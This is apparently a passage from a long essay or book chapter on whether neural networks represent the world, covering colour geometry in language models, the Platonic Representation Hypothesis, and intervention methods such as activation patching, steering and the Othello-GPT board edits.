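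Abdou and colleagues compared the two spaces using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares the relations between items instead of their positions. For each of the 153 pairs of the eighteen terms, they calculated how similar the model's two vectors were and how similar the two colours look, using exp(−0.001 × distance²) for the colours. With this formula, colours 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90 and colours 50 units apart have a similarity of 0.08. Kendall's τ measures how closely the orders of the two sets of similarities match. It is the share of comparisons that agree minus the share that disagree, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the value expected by chance.

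| Source of the vectors for colour words | τ, best layer | τ, average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| fastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.23 | – |
| Co-occurrence statistics, three versions | 0.11–0.17 | – |

The match is real but modest. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.24 means the model and CIELAB agree on 62% of comparisons, such as whether red is closer to orange than green is to blue, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the colours removed the effect, and smaller versions of BERT scored lower, down to 0.08 for the smallest. But BERT's best layer scored only slightly higher than fastText, which has no layers and does not process sentences.

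Abdou and colleagues also trained linear maps from the models' vectors to CIELAB coordinates. The maps' selectivity, the variance they explained beyond a control with shuffled colours, reached 0.78. These scores are weaker evidence than the τ values, even though they are much higher. To get a vector for each of the 330 samples, the researchers averaged the vectors of the terms people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each one. A sample that half the people called "blue" and half called "turquoise" therefore lies halfway between those two vectors, and that position comes from the survey responses. With only 18 terms and about a thousand dimensions, a linear map could send each term's vector to almost any colour, so even random vectors for the terms might score well. Shuffling the colours does not test for this, because it also destroys the information from the survey. Every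 baseline scored at least 0.70, which fits this explanation.

Other researchers have since reported related findings for more language models, according to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026). But Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found only weak matches with CIELAB in six newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.2, peaking in early or middle layers and falling towards the output. The same models' geometries for different languages matched each other better, scoring from 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that text-only models learn a geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. Yet linear probes classified colours with 96.7% accuracy at the layers where the match with CIELAB peaked, so a layer can contain very usable information about colour even if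 its geometry doesn't closely match colour space.

### The octopus and the reply to it

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. As Williams retells their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus that knows no English listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders with messages much like the other islander's. The octopus has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal "coconut" with them. Bender and Koller think that it does not understand the word, and that text-only language models are in the same position.

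Bender and Koller's argument concerns understanding, but it also applies to representation. A text-only model receives and produces only words, so it seems to have no link to anything else. This assumes that only contact with coconuts could link the model to coconuts, which is questionable. People blind from birth know a striking amount about which colours are similar, as Abdou and colleagues note, and they must have learned much of this through language. Unlike the octopus, though, they have plenty of other contact with the world their words describe. Anders Søgaard has replied to Bender and Koller that if the octopus's internal states mirror relations among things on the islands, this shared structure could link those states to those things.

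Williams thinks this answer is incomplete because the system must also exploit the correspondence. This requirement raises the octopus problem in a new form, since whether a correspondence is relevant to success depends on the system's tasks, and a text-only model's tasks seem to involve only text. Williams replies that a text task can still depend on facts about the world.

Whether a model's answer succeeds depends on the model's task. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard yet, "Warsaw" would be a false answer but still a good prediction of what people write. Williams determines a model's task from its training, as Shea's theory suggests. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams concludes that later training on human ratings can give a model a task that involves the world, whereas pretraining gives it only the task of predicting text.

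Even a purely pretrained model could exploit a correspondence with the world to predict text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the true relations between countries and capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. But it might also predict the text from the statistics of words alone. Because those statistics partly mirror the world, the model's internal geometry would too, as a side effect. The model would then be exploiting a correspondence with language, and the geometry's match with the world would be no more relevant than the match between our three activations and the alphabet.

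There is good evidence that language could supply much of this geometry. fastText did almost as well on colour as BERT. Barenholtz recovered rough maps of the world from fixed word vectors, and also used the vectors to separate sentences about pain from similar sentences without pain and to identify emotions in stories whose writer was told not to name them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* explains how the geometry can arise. How often the names of two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year. The paper proves that, in simple word-embedding models, a pattern like this produces a circle of months. Similar patterns produce a curved line of historical dates and a curved sheet of places.

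As with Marseille and Nice, the match with the world is no coincidence. But we can only find out whether this match or the match with word statistics explains the model's success in cases where the two differ. For example, texts may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Williams proposes changing a layer's geometry to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, then checking which change improves the model's performance more. Performance would have to mean predicting probable words if the model is only pretrained, and giving true answers if its later training rewarded truth.

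Nobody had run the full comparison when Williams wrote. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models worse at naming its country. But they did not test the rival geometry, and they scored purely pretrained models on whether their answers were true. Until someone makes the comparison, a correspondence with language alone remains a serious rival explanation for results like those of the colour study.

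### Comparing networks with each other

If a network trained only on photographs has the same geometry as one trained on sentences, that geometry is unlikely to come from a quirk of language. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, and the paper compares photographs and sentences to two sets of shadows cast by one world.

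They describe a network's geometry by its kernel, a table of the similarities between its vectors for every pair of inputs:

K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

Here f(xᵢ) is the vector for input i, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Networks with different numbers of units can still have kernels of the same size, so we can compare them. The most common way to do this is centred kernel alignment (CKA). We first centre each kernel by subtracting from every entry the average of its row, and then calculate:

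CKA(K, L) = Tr(K̄L̄) / √(Tr(K̄K̄) × Tr(L̄L̄))

K̄ and L̄ are the centred kernels. Because they are symmetric, Tr(K̄L̄) is the sum of the products of their matching entries. After normalisation, the result is 1 if the kernels match apart from overall scale, and 0 if their entries are uncorrelated.

Suppose one network places Lisbon, Madrid and Rome at −1, 0 and 1 along a line, while another gives each city its own unit, so that all three are equally far apart. Their centred kernels are:

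| | Lisbon | Madrid | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lisbon** | 1 and 2/3 | 0 and −1/3 | −1 and −1/3 |
| **Madrid** | 0 and −1/3 | 0 and 2/3 | 0 and −1/3 |
| **Rome** | −1 and −1/3 | 0 and −1/3 | 1 and 2/3 |

The products of matching entries add up to 2. The squares of the first network's entries add up to 4, and the squares of the second's add up to 2. The alignment is therefore 2/√(4 × 2), or about 0.71, even though the second network contains no information about where the cities are.

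For their main results, Huh and colleagues used a more local measure. For each input, they found the 10 nearest neighbours in each of two networks and calculated the share that the networks had in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on a wider range of tasks were more alike. To compare vision with language, they ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision networks and the captions through language models, then compared the neighbours. Better language models matched vision networks more closely.

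The highest score in this comparison was 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their 10 nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, so the overlap is far from random, but the two kinds of network still differed on most neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a high score.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. In the ideal solution, the inner product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

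PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

The pointwise mutual information of a and b is high when they occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event in the world produced exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events shared either, then images, sentences and events would all occur together with the same probabilities, so networks for images and for sentences would end up with the same kernel. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the real world isn't like this. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a sentence leaves out most of what is in a photograph. In line with their argument, longer and more detailed captions produced higher alignment.

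### Correcting for the size of the networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike that have nothing to do with the world. First, larger networks can be wider. In a space with many more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are all about equally far apart, like the three cities with a unit each, so two unrelated networks of this kind have nearly the same kernel and a high CKA score. Second, larger networks can be deeper. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 chances of a good match by luck.

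Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that images no longer go with their own descriptions, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They take as a threshold t a score that shuffled data reach only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = max((s − t) / (1 − t), 0)

They then repeated the comparison of language models with vision networks on 204 pairs of models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks.

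| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | All positions, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

After the correction, there was little evidence that better models converge on the same overall geometry, or even on the same distances between nearby points, but they did increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say that it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it.

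The correction weakens Huh and colleagues' evidence less than the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 might suggest, because their main results already used nearest neighbours. They report in an appendix that CKA had shown only a very weak trend. The bigger problem is that their evidence supports a much weaker claim than the one they make. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank kinds of agreement from weakest to strongest, and find that the Platonic hypothesis requires the strongest kind, while the evidence for it shows one of the weakest.

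Newer work supports some convergence. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in more recent language models if the captions are clean and informative, although vision and language networks remain much less alike than two networks of the same kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) comes closer to testing whether networks use this shared geometry. For each word, it finds the direction in a network's internal state that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. The directions in vision and language networks mostly matched after a single rotation. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to a vision–language model's internal code for part of an image changed which object the model named there.

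### Why agreement does not settle content

Landau and Keren distinguish a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, from an ambitious one, on which they are recovering the structure of reality itself. The ambitious reading resembles the view of some philosophers of science that successful theories approach the truth. Landau and Keren object to it because kernel alignment compares networks with each other and does not solve the disjunction problem.

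If two vision networks both place cows photographed at night among the horses, for example, their alignment rises whether or not this counts as a mistake. Landau and Keren say that to settle what the networks represent, we would have to identify the states that carry content, explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and find out what they cause inside the network. They suggest that it may not make sense to ask what a network's states represent apart from any particular task.

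They take the results of Gröger and colleagues as a sign that this worry matters in practice. But their argument holds without those results, because even perfect alignment, fully corrected for size, would not settle what the geometry represents. Alignment can still narrow the possibilities. A vision network has no access to the spelling of city names, so agreement between vision and language networks would be evidence against the idea that a language model's geometry merely reflects the alphabet. It would not show which of the many things that photographs and captions have in common the geometry represents.

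### Simple features dominate the geometry

All these comparisons rely on the assumption that a network's geometry fairly reflects what the network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this assumption on networks that had to perform two tasks at once. The networks received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy task was to copy one input, and the hard task was to determine whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both tasks perfectly and computed both outputs from the last hidden layer in the same simple way.

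That layer nevertheless represented the two features very unevenly. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activation vectors and the hard feature for about 5%. If the two features vary along separate directions, changing the easy one moves a vector about ten times as far, in squared distance, as changing the hard one. Whether two inputs have nearby vectors then depends mainly on whether they share the easy feature.

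Comparisons between networks can be badly misleading as a result. In representational similarity analysis, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Some networks that computed hard features even looked more like networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs than like others trained on the same tasks.

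The gap exists partly because networks learn easy features first. It narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first. The other reason is that networks can compute a hard feature in more ways. To detect whether two shapes differ, the sameness network uses one unit for "only the first is a diamond" and another for "only the second is a diamond". A different network could use one unit for "at least one is a diamond" and another for "both are diamonds", and subtract the second from the first.

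| Shapes | Units in the sameness network | Units in the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Two diamonds | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Two circles | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Diamond, then circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Circle, then diamond | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both networks would get every case right. But the sameness network gives the two matching cases the same vector and separates the two mixed ones, while the other network does the opposite. Their kernel alignment is only 0.2, whereas the two city networks had an alignment of 0.71 even though one of them had no information about geography.

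The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. Lampinen and colleagues found it in transformers and in some image networks, but another type of image network gave more weight to an object's shape than to its colour, even though colour was easier to learn. Randomly switching off units during training slightly reversed the bias in simple networks trained with one common method.

Both high and low similarity scores can be hard to interpret. A weak match with the CIELAB colour space doesn't show that a model makes little use of colour, because other differences between the colour words may dominate its geometry. A strong match between two networks may reflect simple features that almost any training would produce. Lampinen and colleagues could tell that the hard feature mattered as much as the easy one because they also changed the activations directly. Moving a vector along the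 hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the easy feature.

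## Experiments that change a network's internal states

Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal state by changing that state, letting the rest of the network run as usual and seeing what happens to the output. Such interventions are a more direct test than probes or comparisons of geometry. Neuroscientists can intervene only crudely in a brain, but anyone with a copy of an artificial network can set any activation to any value.

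### Ablation, interchange and steering

Ablation removes a state, often by setting its activations to 0, to test whether the network needs it. If we hold h₃ and h₄ at 0 in the sameness network, its outputs are still correct for the eight inputs whose faces match but wrong for the other eight. These errors fit the proposal that h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the faces differ.

However, 0 is also the pair's normal value for matching faces, so this ablation does more than delete information. It makes the later layers process every input as though the faces matched. Ablation can also miss a state that can affect the output. Holding k₄ at 0 changes none of the sixteen answers, because k₁ and k₂ are enough to produce the right one each time. Yet forcing k₄ to 1 can turn a "no" into a "yes".

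An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, uses two inputs. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records part of its internal state. They then run the network on the other input, the base, and overwrite the same part with the recorded values. This tests whether the part has the specific effect expected if it represents what the researcher proposes. Geiger and colleagues note that the method also restricts that part to values the network produces on real inputs.

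Steering adds a vector v to the activation vector h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how far the activations are moved. The vector often comes from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation vector for one kind of input from the average for another. Steering tests whether moving the activations in a given direction changes the output consistently.

All three methods support narrower conclusions than people often draw from them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If changing a layer's activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, then the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. But the network may also produce refusals through other pathways, and the same change may not work on new attempts to trick the chatbot.

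### Swapping part of the sameness network's state

Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 1, 1), two diamonds and two smiling faces, and the source input is (1, 1, 1, 0), in which the second face frowns. On the base, all four units in the first hidden layer are 0 and the answer is "yes". On the source, h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0. Copying these two values into the base run gives a first hidden layer of (0, 0, 1, 0). In the next layer, k₁ and k₃ are 0 while k₂ and k₄ are 1, so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

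By itself, this flip is weak evidence. The shapes match in both inputs, so h₁ and h₂ are 0 in both. The swap therefore makes the base's hidden layer identical to the source's, so the network had to give the source's answer. Combining two inputs that have the same answer is more informative.

| Base | Answer | Source | Answer | First hidden layer after the swap | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
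| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Yes | (1, 1, 1, 0) | No | (0, 0, 1, 0) | No |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | No | (1, 1, 1, 0) | No | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Yes | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Yes | (1, 0, 0, 0) | No |

In the middle row, only the shapes differ in the base and only the faces differ in the source, so the network outputs "no" for both. After the swap, it combines the base's mismatched shapes with the source's mismatched faces and outputs "yes". This could not happen if h₃ and h₄ merely pushed the output towards "no".

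The pair is causally involved if changing it sometimes changes the answer. The proposal about content also predicts which answer the network will give. For all 256 choices of base and source, the network gives the predicted answer, which is the correct one for the base's shapes and the source's faces.

The swaps also produce the kind of error that Harding requires of a representation. In the first row, the faces match, but h₃ and h₄ have the values for faces that differ. The network's "no" is wrong for the picture it received but would be right for a picture whose faces differ. A deflationist can still describe this result as changing |x₃ − x₄| from 0 to 1. But the experiment rules out that h₃ and h₄ affect the answer in a way unrelated to their supposed content.

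### Othello-GPT

The best-known interventions on a trained network involve the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of the discs on the board, and a list of the moves so far doesn't give those colours directly.

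In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its input was a series of codes for squares, such as E3 or F4, with no information about the rules or the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 championship games.

The version trained on random games chose an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues retrained the network without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

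They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe with a hidden layer might have computed the board state rather than reading it from the network, but on the untrained network it did hardly better than the linear probe. Training had therefore made the board state much easier to recover, though its representation did not seem to be linear.

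To find out whether the network used this information, they edited the board. Suppose square E6 holds a white disc. They wanted the activations to be those for the same board with a black disc on E6, so they adjusted the activation vector x in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the cross-entropy between the probe's prediction and the edited board. Each step reduces L by moving the activations towards values that the probe classifies as "black" for E6. The researchers repeated this at each layer from the fourth to the last because later layers partly restored the original disc, using information from unedited activations.

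For an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Each wrong choice therefore counts as two errors. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, which is about one wrong move for every 17 boards. On another thousand boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

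This is unusually good evidence that the content of an internal state guides the network's outputs. The edited state does not match the game so far, but the network predicts moves that would be legal if it did. This fits what Baker and colleagues count as misrepresentation at Level 3. The unreachable boards make it hard to explain the result as a memorised response to familiar positions.

Li and colleagues also measured how much changing each disc affected the probability of the network's top move. In the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered most were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, as we would expect if it was predicting good moves and not just legal ones.

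### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the network does represent the board linearly. Their linear probe succeeded because they labelled the discs of the player about to move "mine" and the opponent's discs "yours".

The sameness network helps explain why "mine" and "yours" work better as labels than black and white. Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. To get colour from ownership, a probe has to compute whether two things match, which no weighted sum can do. The nonlinear probes could do it with their hidden layer. The labels also fit the Othello network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier positions, since some draw only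 on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's.

Labelling squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" made the network's representation of the board simple to edit. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for one of these labels on a given square to the activations at every layer. The table compares the errors before and after their edits.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
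|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board late in the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the direction for "just flipped" | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The last row is about whether the latest move had flipped a disc, another property they found. Removing this property made the network's predictions fit a board on which the disc hadn't flipped, though this edit worked less reliably than the others.

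They also found that the board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the full board does, even when they counted only the squares needed to make each move legal. The network may have a simpler method for late positions, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves anyway. Yet editing the board representation still changed its late predictions, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler method.

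### Later work on games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board, but they only read the models' internal states and did not edit them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used ablation to look for a second copy of the board. A linear probe at the end of layer 5 was 99.4% accurate. After the researchers removed the directions that the probe used, a newly trained probe was 33% accurate, which is no better than guessing among three labels. This is good evidence against a second linear copy in that layer, though there could be a nonlinear one.

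In the most informative follow-up, *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on game records from two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, a move flips only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line, and in another, it deletes the trapped discs. The researchers then edited a network's representation of the board in one game using probe directions from the other, and this worked almost as well as using the matching directions. It worked even for standard Othello and the deletion game, where the directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.67 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Evidently, directions that are only moderately similar can have much the same effect.

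Sharing one board format across games creates a problem, because the same moves can lead to different boards under different rules. Chawla and colleagues found a small group of components in layers 4 and 5 that determines which rules the network applies. They steered these components on openings that were legal both in standard Othello and in the variant where only the end discs flip. Before steering, standard Othello's moves received 0.48 of the total probability given to moves that were legal in just one of the games. Steering raised this share to 0.68 in one direction and lowered it to 0.01 in the other, while steering a comparable attention head had no effect.

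Ablating the same components lowered the total probability on legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A researcher who looked only at the average score might have concluded that the components did little. Chawla and colleagues caution that they tested only one small architecture and pairs of games in equal proportions, and that they looked mainly at linear structure. They also edited boards at all eight layers at once, which they say may be more than necessary.

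Researchers have extended the method beyond Othello. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied Nanda and colleagues' method to a transformer trained on Sudoku and reported a world model organised around the puzzle's substructures, whereas Othello-GPT represents its board square by square. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used interventions to show that a transformer trained on routes through streets uses an internal map of the streets to navigate.

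### Changing an intermediate step in a large language model

In a game, researchers know the true state of the board and can check every edit against the rules. Language models don't allow such a clear check, but some similar experiments on them have worked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

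The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify Texas and then its capital. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original, with 30 million components that they call features. Many features are active only for recognisable topics, such as Texas or state capitals. The researchers traced which features influenced which others, grouped features with related meanings and labelled the groups. They then intervened on the original model.

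Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the "Texas" features less active and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led to answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features were active for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when they stood for something other than a US state. The model seems to use a shortcut from Dallas to Austin as well as the two-step route.

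This swap has the same weakness as the first swap on the sameness network. "Sacramento" is also the answer to the Oakland prompt, so features that meant "say Sacramento" would have had the same effect as features that meant "California". Another ablation helps to separate these two explanations. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged, but the model stopped favouring Austin, so the Texas features don't seem to produce a capital by themselves. A stricter test would move the California features into a question about a state's largest city and check whether the answer became "Los Angeles".

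The same paper describes an intermediate state that represents words the model may write later. Asked to continue a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at the line break, the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention had no effect at the other positions they tried.

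Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these results are selective. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in about half the poems. These figures measure how often they found something to test, not how often a swap then succeeded. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, and say that even the satisfying accounts capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

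Some of their checks are also weaker than they look. The procedure fixes all activations before a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects on other features will match the diagram. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answers, which the procedure does not guarantee.

### Effects through dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed by making a network do something it never does on its own. Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The intervention must act on a direction that combines two parts, one that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but never varies.

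We can build an example by adding a dormant unit k₆ to the sameness network next to the idle unit k₅, which is 1 when the faces differ but has no effect. The dormant unit has an outgoing weight of 1, but it is 0 on every input, so it never influences an answer either. Now consider the direction that points equally along both:

v = (1/√2, 1/√2)

Suppose we replace only the part of the activation that lies along v. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), where k₅ and k₆ are both 0. The source has different faces, so its k₅ is 1 and its k₆ is 0. The source's component along v is 1/√2, so the swap changes the base's k₅ and k₆ to 1/2 each. The dormant unit, k₆, is now active and adds 0.5 to the output, which flips the answer to "no". But if we copy both units in full, k₅ becomes 1, k₆ stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change. A researcher who ran only the first swap could easily conclude that v represents whether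 the faces differ and that the network uses it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model that had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that replacing the activations along one illusory direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Replacing all the activations in the same component, including that direction, increased the preference by 8%.

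Trying more combinations can expose the problem. In the example, on the base (1, 0, 1, 1), different faces should change the output from "no" to "yes", but swapping along v leaves it at "no" because k₆ can only raise the output. Checking that the edited activations are of a normal size would not expose the problem, because the swap along v moves the activations a shorter distance than the natural change from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

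According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. The original sameness network shows how this could be true. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 0, 1) as the source. The faces differ in both, so both answers are "no". If we copy only h₃, then h₃ and h₄ are both 0 and the answer changes to "yes". If we copy h₃ and h₄ together, the answer stays "no". As in the illusion, copying part of the state has an effect that copying the whole state does not, yet h₃ is an ordinary working part of the network. The mismatch shows that h₃ is not the complete vehicle, but it doesn't show that h₃ plays no role. In the language model too, a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine had a larger effect than replacing the whole state.

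A single successful swap along a direction found by searching is poor evidence that the network normally uses that direction. If swapping the whole state has a different effect, that is a reason to investigate further. This concern applies much less to the Othello results, because a dormant pathway would have to produce the right set of legal moves for each of a thousand edited boards. The network would need a second, normally unused method for working out which moves are legal.

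### States that a network never normally enters

Even a real pathway can behave differently under unnatural conditions. On natural inputs, h₃ is always 0 or 1. If we steer it to 200 on an input with different shapes, k₂ becomes 199, k₃ is 1 and k₄ is 200. The output is 199 − 0.99 − 198 = 0.01, so the network answers "no". If a larger h₃ simply meant "the faces differ", the network would answer "yes", as it does when h₃ is 1. This failure comes from steering h₃ far outside its normal range, so it doesn't show what h₃ represents in normal use.

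Interchange interventions reduce this risk but don't remove it in larger networks, because each part of the altered state may have a natural value even if the combination never occurs. In the sameness network, every swap of h₃ and h₄ happens to produce a hidden layer that some real input would also produce. The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku were further from normal operation, since the researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values.

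One reply to the objection that an edit merely disrupts the network is that damage rarely produces competent behavior. After the edits, Othello-GPT's predictions followed the rules even for boards that no game could reach, whereas a disrupted network would be expected to make illegal moves. This reply is persuasive when the predicted effect is as specific as a list of legal moves, but much less so when an experiment reports only that a model became more or less likely to refuse a request.

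Another response is to keep the edited activations close to natural ones. Steering normally follows a straight line, but the natural states may lie along a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A path around the circle from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, but a straight line misses both. The line's midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day is much closer than any other.

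Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared these two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activation vectors for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The two methods then differ in where they interpolate:

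straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the starting and final activation vectors, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s turns a position on the curve back into an activation vector. As t goes from 0 to 1, both methods move the activations from h₀ to h₁, but along different paths.

Along the curve, the model's most probable answer changed smoothly from one day to the next. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any day. The researchers also measured how far the model's outputs strayed from those it gives without intervention. Lower scores in the table mean more natural outputs.

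| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curve did 2.8 times better. Wurgaft and colleagues then worked in the opposite direction. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to stay on the curve. The resulting paths followed the curve more closely than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days of the week. The match was looser for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

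Two other papers from 2026 found that steering along a curve can work better than steering in a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* steered a model's prediction of a number towards an average of 500. Straight-line steering could reach that average but made the prediction much too spread out, while steering along the curve kept the spread about right. *Curveball Steering* found that curved paths were more reliable than straight ones in many settings, in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

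These results suggest that steering sometimes fails because it moves the network's internal state along the wrong path, so a failed push along a straight line isn't good evidence that the network lacks a representation. They also partly address the concern about geometry, because here the shape of the internal states predicts what the network will do. But that shape depends partly on the researchers' choices. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) points out that Wurgaft and colleagues decide how a concept is arranged before fitting the curve, and it does not claim that a true smooth surface exists.

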